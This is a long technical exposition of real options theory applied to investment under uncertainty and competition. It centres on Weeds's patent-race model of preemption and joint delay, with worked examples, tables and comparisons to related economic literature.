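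This result depends on how V grows in years without a collapse. If it grows by 8 percent in those years, enough to offset the risk of collapse, the trigger rises to about 3.7 times the cost. Average growth is still zero, but waiting now protects the firm against a collapse. McDonald and Siegel mention that Robert Merton had found the same for shares, where the possibility of complete ruin makes a call option more valuable. A firm should therefore check whether its growth estimate already allows for the risk of collapse before adding that risk to the discount rate.

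Ha-Duong and Morel studied a less sudden loss, in which the opportunity disappears for good if V ever falls to some floor. They had in mind cases like NASDAQ's removal of shares that trade below a dollar. With r at 4 percent, growth of 1 percent and σ at 0.2, a floor at 80 percent of the cost lowers the trigger from 2.46 to 2.16 times the cost. With σ at 0.6, the same floor lowers it from 8.17 to 4.45 times the cost. At the lower volatility, a floor at a fifth of the cost makes almost no difference, so a firm can usually ignore the risk of losing a project if its value would have to fall very far first.

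Prices of many goods tend to return to a normal level after a rise or fall, which economists call mean reversion. Dixit and colleagues give the example of durable goods, which people don't buy again for a while after a purchase. When V is far above its normal level, the firm expects it to fall, so waiting costs more than when V is below that level and expected to rise.

One worked example uses a discount rate of 5 percent, a volatility of 0.2 and a fairly strong pull of the project's value, V, towards a normal level of 1. Under geometric Brownian motion with no growth, β would be 2.16 at every value of V. With mean reversion, the figure that replaces β is 8.54 when V is 2, so the delay from waiting for V to rise another 1 percent would reduce the present value of the payoff by over 8 percent. For a project whose cost is also 1, the trigger is about 1.46, compared with 1.86 without mean reversion.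 A firm that treats a temporary boom as permanent would therefore wait for a value the project is unlikely to reach.

Combining these features makes the calculation harder. *Re-examining the investment-uncertainty relationship in a real options model* allows both jumps and mean reversion in a project's earnings, includes Sarkar's model as a special case, and relies on simulation for its main results.

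A firm choosing between two projects may need more than one trigger. *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects* (Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve, 2003) considers an investor who can build either a small gas plant or a larger, more expensive nuclear one, and can later replace the gas plant with the nuclear one by paying the nuclear plant's full cost. The investor should build the gas plant if the price of electricity is fairly low but above that plant's trigger, and the nuclear plant if the price is very high. Near the price at which the two are equally profitable, the investor should build neither and wait to see which way the price goes.

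An investor waiting in the middle range will therefore build the gas plant if the price drops far enough, because the chance of needing the nuclear plant has become too small to wait for. Décamps and colleagues show that having a second project to choose from is itself a reason to wait. Dixit's 1993 argument that the investor could value each project separately and pick the better one is therefore wrong whenever the smaller project is sometimes worth building.

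## Adding a rival: how the fear of being beaten brings investment forward

The triggers computed so far apply to a firm that can wait as long as it likes. If the firm is racing a competitor for the same patent, a rule such as "wait until the project is worth twice its cost" may be badly wrong. Economists first used models without uncertainty, where the reasoning is easier to follow, to work out how a rival changes the timing of investment.

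### A rival, but no uncertainty

That work began with a puzzle about why firms are slow to adopt new technology. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, gives the example of the basic oxygen furnace, a large improvement in steelmaking that dates from 1949. No major American steel producer installed one until 1964.

Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, studied two firms that can each adopt a cost-saving technology. The first to adopt takes profit from the other, but the technology gets cheaper to install over time. Each firm commits to an adoption date at the outset.

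Suppose each firm earns 10 a year at the start. If only one firm has the new technology, it earns 20 a year and its rival earns 9. Once both have it, they earn 14 each. The interest rate is 5 percent. Installation costs 150 today and gets about 14 percent cheaper every year.

Each year of delay saves a firm about 20 percent of the cost, through interest and a lower price. The leader gains 10 a year by adopting, so it should wait until the cost has fallen to 50, after about seven years. The follower gains only 5 a year, the difference between 9 and 14, so it waits until the cost is 25, after about twelve years. Compared with both firms keeping the old technology forever, the leader is better off by 38 in today's money and the follower by 27.

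In Reinganum's equilibrium, as in this example, the two firms adopt at different dates and the leader does better. The follower would rather lead, but each firm has fixed its date in advance. Hoppe points out that this amounts to assuming neither firm sees what the other has done until it is too late to respond.

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) dropped that assumption. If one firm plans to adopt after seven years, its rival does better by adopting slightly earlier and taking the leader's profits. The first firm then does better by moving earlier still, and so on. In the example, this continues back to about year three, when installation still costs 95. Adopting first that early is so expensive that leading and following are both worth 24, and neither firm wants to go any earlier. The follower still adopts in year twelve.

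So both firms end up worse off than with fixed dates, including the one that would have followed anyway. This is preemption, and Fudenberg and Tirole call the condition that stops it rent equalisation, "rent" meaning profit above the normal return. They proved that rent equalisation holds for two firms and showed that it does not hold in general for more. They also found that both firms can adopt late together if the gain from going first is small enough, but late adoption together is not possible with the numbers above.

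### Random demand

Frank Smets added uncertainty in a 1991 working paper. In his model of entry into a market with random demand, one firm enters early and the other waits for demand to grow. Azevedo and Paxson (2010) name Smets's work as the first in the real-options literature to let firms respond to each other. Huisman, Kort and colleagues build the standard models in *Strategic Investment Under Uncertainty* on his work.

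*The Strategic Exercise of Options* (Grenadier, 1996) applied the same approach to two property developers, each of whom owns an old building and can replace it with a better one at a fixed cost. Construction takes time, the rent on a new building depends on demand and on how many new buildings there are, and one developer's new building lowers the rent on the other's old one. If demand starts low, one developer builds when demand reaches the leader's trigger, and the other builds at a higher trigger. *Real Options and Strategic Competition* (Boyer, Gravel and Lasserre, 2004) describes the model in detail.

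Grenadier also found that a fall in demand can set off a building boom. Suppose there are two developers and demand is already above the follower's trigger. If one builds, the other will copy it at once, so going first gains nothing, and they may both decide to wait for demand to rise further. If demand then falls to the follower's trigger, a developer who builds can expect to have the only new building for a while. Each therefore starts building for fear that the other will, which looks to an outsider like irrational overbuilding.

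### Weeds's patent race

In Smets's and Grenadier's models, a firm that invests is certain to get returns, though their size varies and it may have to wait for them. In Weeds's model, the firm may get nothing, because its rival may make the discovery first. Each of two identical firms can pay a one-time sunk cost K to start a project with discovery rate h, and the first to succeed receives X, the value of the patent on that day. X follows the same random process as the project value in the previous section, with growth μ and volatility σ.

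Several simplifications make the model solvable. Each firm's discovery rate is constant and does not depend on whether the other firm is active. The firms are indifferent to risk, and both know all the model's parameters. X starts too low for either to invest immediately. Each firm's plan depends only on the current prize and on whether its rival has started. This rules out strategies in which the firms threaten and punish each other over time, although Weeds notes that the equilibria she finds would still be equilibria if such strategies were allowed.

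The example below uses an interest rate of 4 percent, no growth in the prize, a volatility of 0.2 and a cost of 1, so prizes are expressed as multiples of the cost. The discovery rate is 0.06, so a single project takes nearly 17 years on average. This is slow research, and later in the section the rate is higher.

With no rival, the project is worth 0.6 times the prize. It breaks even at a prize of 1.67, but the firm should wait to invest until the prize reaches 3.33.

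Weeds works backwards to find what two rivals do, starting with the follower. The follower's decision is the simplest because the leader has already invested and can take no further action.

### The follower's two reasons to change its plan

The leader's research reduces the value of the follower's project from hX/(r + h − μ) to hX/(r + 2h − μ), because the follower now has to make the discovery before the leader does. In the example, each unit of the prize is worth 0.375 to the follower, down from 0.6, and the break-even prize rises from 1.67 to 2.67. If the follower still waited until its project was worth twice its cost, as a firm with no rival would, it would invest when the prize reached 5.33.

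But waiting has also become more expensive. In each year that the follower holds back, there is a 6 percent chance that the leader makes the discovery and the opportunity disappears. As in McDonald and Siegel's case of a project that might suddenly become worthless, the follower adds this chance to its interest rate, so it discounts the value of waiting at 10 percent a year, up from 4 percent. The root β in the trigger formula then rises from 2 to 2.79. Calling this new root β₁, the follower's trigger is

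T = K × β₁/(β₁ − 1) × (r + 2h − μ)/h

The markup over break-even, β₁/(β₁ − 1), is 1.56 instead of 2, so the follower invests when the prize reaches 4.16.

The leader's research therefore raises the follower's trigger from 3.33 to 5.33 by making the project less valuable, and brings it back down to 4.16 by making it more dangerous to wait. Weeds notes that in earlier models such as Smets's, a rival reduced the value of investing but did not change the option value of waiting, so a rival could only delay the follower's investment.

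In her model, a rival can on balance make a firm invest earlier or later. With a volatility of 0.5 and everything else the same, a firm with no rival would wait until the prize reached 8.20, while a firm whose rival had already started would invest at 7.75. When the prize is very uncertain, the option to wait is worth more, so a firm has more to lose if its rival succeeds while it waits.

### What it is worth to lead

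The leader knows that the follower will come in at 4.16. Until then, it has the research to itself and its project is worth more. Once the follower has started, the two firms have equal chances of winning and their projects are worth the same. If X is below T, the value of leading is

L(X) = hX/(r + h − μ) − K − D × (X/T)^β₁

where D is the amount the leader loses when the follower starts, the difference between hT/(r + h − μ) and hT/(r + 2h − μ). The last factor, (X/T)^β₁, is the present value of receiving 1 at the moment the prize first reaches T, provided the leader has not made the discovery by then. In the example, D is 0.935.

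The follower's option is worth

F(X) = [hT/(r + 2h − μ) − K] × (X/T)^β₁

In the example, the amount in brackets is 0.558.

| Prize (X) | Value of leading | Value of following |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | −0.15 | 0.03 |
| 1.98 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2.50 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 3.00 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 3.50 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 4.16 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Leading and following are worth the same at a prize of 1.98, and again from 4.16 upwards, where the follower would invest immediately after the leader. At any prize in between, leading is worth more. Weeds proves that there is always exactly one prize below the follower's trigger at which the two values are equal.

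The leader invests at this crossing, the prize at which leading and following are worth the same. Mason and Weeds (2009) give the argument in a more general model in *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption*. No firm would go first at a prize where following is worth more, since it could wait. If a firm planned to go first at a prize where leading was worth more, its rival could gain by going slightly earlier.

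The leader invests when the prize reaches 1.98 and the follower when it reaches 4.16. A firm with no rival would wait until 3.33, so the fear of being beaten cuts the leader's trigger by about 40 percent. That is still above the leader's break-even prize, which is 1.67 if no follower ever arrives and about 1.82 allowing for the follower. In this model the leader always invests at some profit, because a firm that stays out can still follow later, an option with some value.

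A firm with an existing business may have more to fear, because a rival could take some of its current profits. According to Boyer and colleagues, Kuno Huisman and Peter Kort found in 1999 that such a firm might rationally invest in a new technology at a negative NPV to keep its rival from adopting it first.

### Why the leader does no better than the follower

The two roles are worth the same even though the leader usually wins. In the example, there is an 82 percent chance that the leader makes the discovery before the prize reaches 4.16, the level at which the follower would start. The leader also wins half of the remaining races, so it wins about 91 percent of the time.

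The follower's advantage is that it pays nothing in those 82 percent of cases. It invests only if the prize more than doubles before the leader finds anything. The leader always pays 1, and it often wins a patent worth little more than it was at the start, or less. At a prize of 1.98, the leader's head start and the follower's chance to wait are worth the same. At a higher prize, the head start is worth more.

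The firms are identical, so nothing determines which one leads. This creates a technical problem, because if both invested at 1.98, each would pay 1 for a project worth 0.74. Fudenberg and Tirole's way of describing strategies in continuous time deals with this. By Hoppe's account, each firm has a half chance of being the leader in their equilibrium. Weeds uses the same framework and then treats one firm as the leader, which gives the same outcome.

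### What the race costs the firms

At a prize of 1.98, the right to start the project would be worth 0.35 to a firm with no rival. In the race between two firms, it is worth 0.07 to each, or 0.14 in total. Some of this loss is unavoidable because the two firms are chasing one patent, but some comes purely from the rush to be first.

One way to separate the two is to fix the roles, as Reinganum's model does, so that one firm is the designated leader and the other may not invest until the leader has. By Weeds's formulas, the leader would wait until the prize reached 2.89, which is still earlier than a firm with no rival would invest, because waiting shortens the time it can research alone. With the prize at 1.98, the leader's position would be worth 0.19 and the follower's 0.10. Even the follower would be better off than in the race, because the leader would start later.

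Neither firm can make a believable promise to stay second. When the prize is 2.5, leading is worth 0.27 and following only 0.14, so the designated follower would gain by breaking its promise and investing first. A firm that expects its rival to do this has to invest before the prize reaches 2.5.

### Faster research, and the return of the NPV rule

A higher discovery rate makes a head start more valuable, because the leader is more likely to finish before the follower gets going. These are the triggers for the same example with faster research:

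| Discovery rate (h) | Break-even, no rival | Leader invests | Firm with no rival invests | Follower invests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.67 | 1.98 | 3.33 | 4.16 |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 2.40 | 2.93 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 2.08 | 2.34 |
| Very large | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

At a discovery rate of 0.2, when an average project takes five years, the leader invests within 5 percent of break-even. At a rate of 1, the gap is too small to show in the table. As the rate approaches infinity, whoever invests first wins at once, so the leader invests as soon as the prize covers the cost. The ordinary NPV rule is correct in this winner-takes-all race.

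The follower's trigger in the last row also follows from the NPV rule. If both firms invested at the same time, each would have a 50% chance of winning, so a prize of 2 would just cover a cost of 1. A firm with no rival would break even at 1 and waits for 2 only because the prize is uncertain. If volatility were 0.5, it would wait for 4.92, while the other two triggers would stay at 1 and 2 in the same limit.

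At the other extreme, when research is very slow, a rival has little effect on when a firm invests. Weeds shows that as h approaches zero, all the triggers converge when measured as hX, the expected yearly return from research. Each firm has such a small chance of success that it barely affects the other's prospects.

So whether the real-options formulas are useful to a firm in a race depends a good deal on how long the research takes compared with how quickly a rival can respond. The discovery rate covers both, because the firms share it, and a firm would have to estimate it before discovering anything.

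### More uncertainty moves the leader less

As volatility increases, the investment trigger of a firm with no rival rises without limit, but the leader of a race is less free to raise its trigger in response. Mason and Weeds studied this in a model where a firm starts to earn a fluctuating income as soon as it invests, and the first to invest may keep an advantage after the second invests.

In one of their examples, the interest rate is 5 percent, the leader keeps three quarters of its income once the follower comes in, and the follower earns half of what a firm would earn alone. Their formulas give these triggers, as multiples of the break-even income for a firm with no rival:

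| Volatility (σ) | Firm with no rival | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.86 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 11.9 | 2.3 |
| No limit | No limit | 4 |

The ceiling of 4 comes from the gap between the leader's three quarters and the follower's half. A wider gap gives a lower ceiling. If the leader has no lasting advantage, there is no ceiling. This is the case in Weeds's patent race, where the two firms have equal chances once both are active, so the leader's trigger rises without limit as volatility grows.

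Mason and Weeds even found cases in which more uncertainty makes the leader invest earlier. In these cases, the leader benefits when the follower arrives, as a phone network might when a second firm makes phones more popular, but the follower still earns much less than the leader. The effect was small for all the numbers they tried. It can occur because the leader invests when leading becomes as good as following, rather than by weighing the gain from a little more delay against the cost, and a rise in volatility changes the value of both leading and following.

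## Deciding whether both firms will hold back instead

In the race just described, each firm invests early only because it expects the other to, and both would earn more if they waited. Weeds found that uncertainty about the prize can make it possible for both firms to delay in the patent race. A small gain from going first has a similar effect in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, where firms know what the technology is worth.

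### Going first brings the rival in

A firm thinking of going first needs to know how long it will have the research to itself. This example uses the same values as the one from the race, with an interest rate of 4 percent, no growth in the prize, a discovery rate of 0.06 and a cost of 1, but volatility is 0.5 instead of 0.2.

With no rival at work, a firm would wait to invest until its project was worth 4.92 times its cost. Once the leader has started, waiting is riskier, so the follower invests when its project is worth 2.91 times its cost, which happens when the prize reaches 7.75. Without that extra risk, it would wait until the prize reached 13.12.

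So the leader shortens its own head start by investing. If it goes first at a prize of 6, the prize only has to rise by a little under a third before the rival joins. The leader has about a 29 percent chance of making the discovery before then. In the calmer example, with a volatility of 0.2, a firm that went first at a prize of 3 would have a 53 percent chance of doing so. Once the rival joins, the leader has lost its head start and has paid its cost earlier than it wanted to.

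Weeds (2002), in *Real Options and Game Theory*, compares the firms to long-distance runners, who tend to stay bunched together until late in the race. Any runner could pull away sooner, but the others would speed up in response, so each waits until near the end to sprint. Similarly, a firm that starts research in effect decides when both firms begin to race. In Smets's model, where the leader's investment does not hurry the follower, the firms could invest together at the best joint date only if the modeller fixed in advance which one would lead.

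### The test for joint delay

Suppose both firms plan to wait and then invest together. The best trigger for them to share is

C = K × β/(β − 1) × (r + 2h − μ)/h

where β is the root for a firm with no rival. The markup over break-even, β/(β − 1), is the same as for a firm alone, but break-even is higher because each project is worth less when the other is also running. The joint trigger is therefore always above the trigger of a firm with no rival. At a volatility of 0.2, the two triggers are 5.33 and 3.33, and at 0.5 they are 13.12 and 8.20. While the firms wait, each one's position is worth

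W(X) = K/(β − 1) × (X/C)^β

Joint delay can hold only if W(X) is at least as large as L(X), the value of leading, at every prize below C. A single exception breaks it, because the prize has to pass through every level on its way up. A firm only needs to check prizes below the follower's trigger. If it invested above that trigger, its rival would follow at once, and both investing immediately is worth less than waiting for C.

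| Volatility (σ) | Prize (X) | Lead now | Wait together | Follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.42 | 1.47 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 1.71 | 1.78 | 1.63 |

At a volatility of 0.2 the test fails, because leading is worth more than waiting together when the prize is between about 2.2 and 4. Each firm knows that the other would invest first somewhere in that range, so the first investment comes earlier, at a prize of 1.98. At a volatility of 0.5 waiting together is always worth more than leading, though only by about 3 percent at a prize of 6. Both firms can then wait until the prize reaches 13.12, while a firm with no rival would invest at 8.20.

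If the prize starts at 3.39, where the leader would invest if these same firms raced, it has about a 26 percent chance of ever reaching 13.12, so there is a nearly three in four chance that neither firm ever starts.

In this example, joint delay becomes possible at a volatility of about 0.375. Just below that level, the first firm invests when the prize reaches about 2.7, while just above it both firms can wait until the prize reaches about 9.25. Weeds warned in a 1999 version of the paper that small differences in the inputs can lead to very different patterns of investment. Near the boundary, nobody could estimate volatility precisely enough to say which pattern to expect.

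The 1999 version also considers opportunities that first appear when the prize is already high, perhaps because somebody else's invention has opened the field. Suppose the prize is 4.5 when this happens in the calmer example, above the follower's trigger of 4.16. Neither firm can gain a head start, because the other would follow immediately, so both may wait until the prize reaches 5.33 even though the test fails. But if the prize falls to 4.16 first, both invest at that point, as the property developers in Grenadier's model do when demand falls.

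### What makes joint delay more likely

Weeds solved the model for a range of inputs and found that joint delay becomes more likely as volatility rises, as the discovery rate falls, and as the interest rate rises. In the last case the growth rate of the prize has to rise by the same amount, so that the cost of waiting stays the same. By the formulas above, these are the volatilities needed for joint delay in the example:

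| Discovery rate (h) | Interest rate (r) | Growth (μ) | Volatility needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4% | 0% | about 0.35 |
| 0.06 | 4% | 0% | about 0.375 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0% | about 0.42 |
| 0.06 | 8% | 4% | about 0.26 |

A higher discovery rate makes a head start more valuable, but the effect is small here. A tenfold increase in the rate raises the volatility needed for both firms to hold back only from 0.35 to 0.42. But if research succeeds as soon as it starts, no level of volatility is high enough. The interest rate matters more, since a higher rate reduces today's value of a cost the firm will pay later.

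A running cost also makes it easier for both firms to hold back. A firm researching alone takes twice as long on average to make the discovery as two firms would, so it pays the running cost for longer, and going first is less attractive. In the 1999 version, each firm pays 1 at the start and a running cost of 0.4 a year, the discovery rate is 0.2 and the interest rate is 5 percent. With a volatility of 0.15 the firms race, and with 0.3 both can wait until the prize reaches 10.6, compared with 8.12 for a firm with no rival. Without the running cost, the test would fail at 0.3.

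In her 2002 article, Weeds calculated how much the firms lose in each case. A project costs 100, the prize is at the level where a single project would just break even, and it grows by 2 percent a year with a volatility of 0.25. The interest rate is 5 percent and the discovery rate is 0.1. A single owner of both research opportunities would value them at 40. Two rivals would race, and their opportunities would be worth a total of 12, or only 1 if the discovery rate were 0.5. If volatility were 0.35 instead, the rivals would hold back, and their opportunities would be worth a total of 47, compared with 51 for a single owner. So when rivals hold back, a firm that ignored its rival and used the ordinary option formula would value the project nearly correctly, but it would invest too soon.

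Mason and Weeds derived an exact condition for joint delay in their own model, where firms earn an income from the day they invest. Let a be the share of a lone firm's income that each firm gets if the two invest together. If they invest at different times, let l be the share the leader keeps once the follower has arrived, and f the follower's share. Joint delay is possible only if

a^β + β(1 − l)f^(β−1) ≥ 1

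In one example, where a is 0.8, l is 0.75, f is 0.6 and the interest rate is 5 percent, joint delay requires a volatility of at least 0.342. If the three shares are equal, the condition for joint delay fails however uncertain the income is. In such a market, the leader's investment makes the follower's project less valuable but creates no risk of ending the follower's opportunity, so the follower has no new reason to hurry. Joint delay in the patent race therefore depends heavily on the danger that the leader's research poses to a rival who waits.

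Weeds's 2002 article, by contrast, suggests that two firms entering a growing market might be able to wait if the first one's advantage is only temporary. The equal-shares case counts against this, at least where nothing else rewards waiting or investing together. The two works also disagree about patent races. Weeds expects the fear of a quick response to deter early investment, but Mason and Weeds list patent races among the cases where a lasting advantage leads firms to invest early. They seem to disagree because they consider different stages of the race. A rival can overtake a firm that has started research, but cannot take away a patent that the firm has won. The decision to start research therefore depends on whether a rival who joins later can catch up.

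### What the firms would do if they cooperated

Joint delay is better for the firms than a race, but a cooperative plan would be better still. Weeds finds that plan by treating the two projects as if one owner controlled both.

In the example, one active project is worth 0.6 for each unit of the prize, and two active projects are worth 0.75 between them. The second project therefore adds only 0.15 per unit while costing as much as the first. A rival firm would value the same project at 0.375 per unit, because it also counts the 0.225 that it takes from the leader by reducing the leader's chance of winning. The cooperating pair ignores that transfer, so it adds the second project much later, when the prize reaches

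K × β₁/(β₁ − 1) × (r + h − μ)(r + 2h − μ)/(h(r − μ))

where β₁ is the follower's root from the race. With a volatility of 0.5, this is 19.37.

The first trigger has no exact formula, but Weeds proves that there is only one and that it is below the joint trigger. In this example it is 9.30, while a firm with a single project would invest earlier, at 8.20. The pair waits longer because if the first project succeeded early, they would lose the chance to run two projects for a much larger prize.

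| Who invests | Trigger at σ = 0.2 | Trigger at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader in a race | 1.98 | 3.39 |
| Follower in a race | 4.16 | 7.75 |
| Firm with no rival | 3.33 | 8.20 |
| First project, cooperative plan | 3.36 | 9.30 |
| Both firms, waiting together | 5.33 | 13.12 |
| Second project, cooperative plan | 10.39 | 19.37 |

Weeds proves that most of this order holds for any inputs. The leader in a race always invests earliest, and the second cooperative project always starts last. The joint trigger is always above both the follower's trigger and the first cooperative one. But the follower's trigger can be above or below both the first cooperative trigger and the trigger of a firm with no rival. In the table, it is above both at a volatility of 0.2 and below both at 0.5.

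Compared with the cooperative plan, joint delay starts the first project too late and the second too early. After a long period with no research, both firms begin at once. Weeds points out that this delay differs from the usual option effect because the firms' fear of each other causes part of it.

The loss from this is small in the example. When volatility is 0.5 and the prize is 3.39, the two firms' positions are worth 1.08 in total if they race, 1.44 if they wait together and 1.47 under the cooperative plan. When volatility is 0.2 and the prize is 1.98, the figures are 0.14, 0.28 and 0.36. Waiting together would double the firms' total value in that second case, but each firm would invest before the joint trigger was reached.

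Rivals would find the cooperative plan hard to carry out because the second firm has a reason to cheat. Once the first firm has invested at 9.30, the second firm's position is worth 2.05 if it waits until 19.37 as agreed, and 2.49 if it invests immediately. The first firm would have to pay it at least 0.44 to wait. The first firm would gain 0.67 from the wait, so both could benefit from a deal, but it would have to be enforceable. Weeds assumes that such payments are possible, or that both projects belong to one company. She regards joint delay as the best the firms could do without payments if they had to invest on the same date.

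### Whether each firm trusts the other to wait

Passing the test shows that joint delay is an equilibrium, but the race is still one too. If each firm expects the other to invest at 3.39 or just after, each should try to invest first, as before. Mason and Weeds confirm this in their more general model, where an equilibrium with one early leader always exists, whatever the volatility.

There are also many equilibria in which the firms wait together. At a volatility of 0.5, any shared trigger from about 8.7 to 13.12 is an equilibrium, and the highest is best for both firms. In the 1999 version, Weeds gives a good reason to expect the highest one. Suppose the firms plan to invest at 10. One of them could instead wait and invest only if the other does. Because 10 is above the follower's trigger of 7.75, its best response to the other's investment is to invest at once, so it loses nothing by going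 second. If the other firm also waits, both gain, so the firms have no reason to settle on a trigger below 13.12.

This argument fails at lower prizes, between 3.39 and 7.75, because the follower is then worse off than the leader, so a firm that watches has something to lose. Weeds acknowledges that the argument cannot rule out a race there. To rule it out, she relies on Fudenberg and Tirole's principle that if one equilibrium is better for everyone than all the others, it is the most reasonable one to expect. She calls racing in these circumstances "attack as a means of defence" and thinks it somewhat irrational.

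I think the principle is weaker than it looks, because a firm can prefer joint delay and still doubt that its rival will wait. At a prize of 6, leading is worth 1.42, while waiting is worth 1.47 if the rival also waits and 1.29 if the rival goes first. If the firm can be sure of getting in first by moving now, it should do so when it thinks the chance that its rival is about to move is above roughly 27 percent.

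That is a substantial doubt, so joint delay is fairly robust at a volatility of 0.5. At 0.4, a doubt of about 7 percent would be enough to end it, and the doubt required approaches zero as volatility falls towards 0.375. A firm also has to consider how much its rival doubts it, because the rival is doing the same calculation.

Gabrieli and Marcato (2010), in *Real Options and Game Theoretical Approaches to Real Estate Development Projects*, examined how much such expectations matter. In their model, two property developers repeatedly choose whether to build or wait, and some situations have two equilibria. They compared a developer who expects the equilibrium that is worse for it with one who treats the two as equally likely. The more pessimistic developer values waiting less, and so may build when the other would wait.

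Applying their rules to the patent race gives a result less favorable to joint delay. At a prize of 6, a firm that expected the worst would value waiting at 1.29 and invest. A firm that thought its rival equally likely to wait or invest would value waiting at 1.38 and also invest. A firm would wait only if it was fairly confident that its rival would wait too.

Unlike in the patent race, firms in some models do not have to rely on each other to choose the better of two equilibria. In *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, two firms in a growing market can each add capacity more than once. If demand is volatile enough, or its growth rate is almost as high as the interest rate, the only equilibrium is for the firms to invest together, and they do so at the best date for society.

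### Consumers and research joint ventures

So far the comparison has counted only the firms' profits. Weeds adds consumers by assuming that they gain a fixed proportion of the patent's value to its owner. She argues that this raises every value by the same proportion and leaves the best investment dates unchanged, so the cooperative plan is also best for society. By the same reasoning, joint delay is better for society than a race, in which both firms invest too soon. The race would be better for society only if early research had some benefit beyond this gain to consumers.

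This step appears to be wrong unless the cost of research rises in the same proportion. If consumers gain as much as the patent holder, the total benefit doubles but the project still costs 1, so the socially best point to start research would be at half the prize. With a volatility of 0.5, the cooperative triggers of 9.30 and 19.37 would fall to about 4.65 and 9.69, and joint delay until 13.12 would be much too late even for the second project.

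Counting consumers' gains can also reverse the ranking of the race and joint delay. If the prize starts at 3.39, the race would be worth 3.45 to society and joint delay 3.24. In this example, the race is better for society whenever consumers gain more than about 63 for each 100 that goes to the patent holder. Consumers' gains could realistically be that large, since inventors often capture well under half of the benefit of what they invent.

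Weeds suggests that her welfare result, along with the usual arguments about shared skills, knowledge and risk, may justify letting rivals form research joint ventures. A venture that controlled both projects could follow the cooperative plan without either firm having to trust or pay the other. But she notes that partners may have less reason to be efficient and may go on to cooperate in selling their products.

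If the firms would otherwise race, the venture would start research later than they would. With a volatility of 0.2, it would start its first project at 3.36 and its second at 10.39, compared with 1.98 and 4.16 in the race. Weeds notes that this conflicts with the usual policy, which asks the partners to show that they will undertake projects that would not otherwise go ahead. On her assumptions, the authorities would need to accept delay as a benefit. But when the calculation includes consumers' gains and keeps the cost of research fixed, the venture is better for society than the race only if consumers gain less than about 40 for each 100 the patent holder earns. The authorities' suspicion of delay is therefore reasonable for inventions that mostly benefit the public.

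The case for a venture is stronger where the firms would otherwise have waited together. At a volatility of 0.5, the venture would start its first project at 9.30 instead of 13.12 and hold back the second until 19.37. In the example, this is better than joint delay however much consumers gain. It also passes the usual policy test, because the venture would start research when neither firm would have started alone. A competition authority would therefore need to know which of the two equilibria the venture would replace, and the firms have an interest in claiming that they would both have waited without it.

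## Changing the assumptions: more firms, secrets, spillovers and unequal rivals

Weeds derived both the race and joint delay from a model of two identical firms that know everything about each other and cannot learn from or copy each other's work. Economists have since dropped these assumptions one at a time. Some of the changes bring investment forward, some delay it, and a few make each firm prefer to invest second.

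### More than two firms

Grenadier's *Option Exercise Games* (2002) models an industry where several firms make the same product and can add capacity in small amounts at any time but cannot remove it later. Demand changes randomly, and extra capacity lowers the price of everything the industry sells. A monopolist holds back because it bears the whole loss from the lower price, while a firm with a tenth of the market bears a tenth of the loss and so holds back much less.

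Novy-Marx (2009), in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, gives formulas for this equilibrium that show how quickly the incentive to wait shrinks as the number of firms grows. Suppose a 1 percent increase in total capacity lowers the price by half a percent. A monopolist adds capacity only when the future revenue from a new unit is worth twice its cost. This threshold falls to 1.33 times the cost with two equal firms, 1.11 with five and 1.05 with ten. Economists concluded from Grenadier's paper that competition brings investment close to the ordinary NPV rule.

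The dispute is over the kind of equilibrium Grenadier used. Each firm commits at the start to a plan that depends only on demand, as Reinganum's firms commit to adoption dates, and never reacts to what the others build. Novy-Marx notes that a firm would have to keep to its plan even after a rival had built so much that further investment lost money, and nothing in the model would make it do so. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, showed that Grenadier's plans stop being an equilibrium once firms can react, because any firm could invest a little sooner and take the others' growth opportunities. They found an equilibrium with reactions in which firms behave as if competition were perfect and the option to delay is worth nothing.

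Novy-Marx then found other equilibria, in which firms react to each other. One reproduces Grenadier's outcome, and in another the firms wait as long as a monopolist would. This last one requires each firm to match any early investment instantly, which is possible only if each sees everything the other does. He does not claim to know which equilibrium firms would reach. So Grenadier's gradual erosion is one possibility among several, and even two firms may be enough to remove the option value completely.

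Perfectly competitive firms wait for a high price before investing, even though their option to delay is worth nothing. With an interest rate of 4 percent, no expected price growth and a price volatility of 0.2, they add capacity only when the price is twice what they need to cover the interest on the cost. Other firms' new capacity stops the price from rising above that level, but it can still fall, so a new unit built then is worth exactly what it costs. John Leahy showed this in 1993. Seeing firms wait for high prices is therefore not enough to show that they value the option to delay.

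### Costs that a rival cannot see

The result is different when many firms want a single prize, because nothing then stops the prize from growing. *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information* (Lambrecht and Perraudin, 1999) studies firms competing for a market with room for only one. Its example is Wal-Mart, which in the 1960s and 1970s opened discount stores in towns too small to support two. If two such firms had equal costs and knew each other's, they would be in the winner-takes-all race, where neither makes a profit.

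In their model, each firm knows its own cost but has only a rough idea of its rival's. Without a rival, raising the trigger by 1 percent lowers the present value of each unit of money received by β percent, as in the markup rule of Dixit and colleagues. A rival adds a second loss, the chance that it will invest while the prize is rising by that 1 percent. If this chance is α percent, the trigger is

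break-even × (β + α)/(β + α − 1)

The formula holds when α is the same at every prize level, which requires a particular distribution of possible costs with no upper limit. At the interest rate of 2.5 percent and volatility of 0.1 that Lambrecht and Perraudin used, a firm with no rival would wait until the prize was 1.56 times break-even. With a rival, the trigger falls to 1.30 times break-even when α is 1.5 and to 1.04 when α is 24. A large α means the firm has a good idea of its rival's cost, so it expects the rival to move soon after the prize reaches a certain level.

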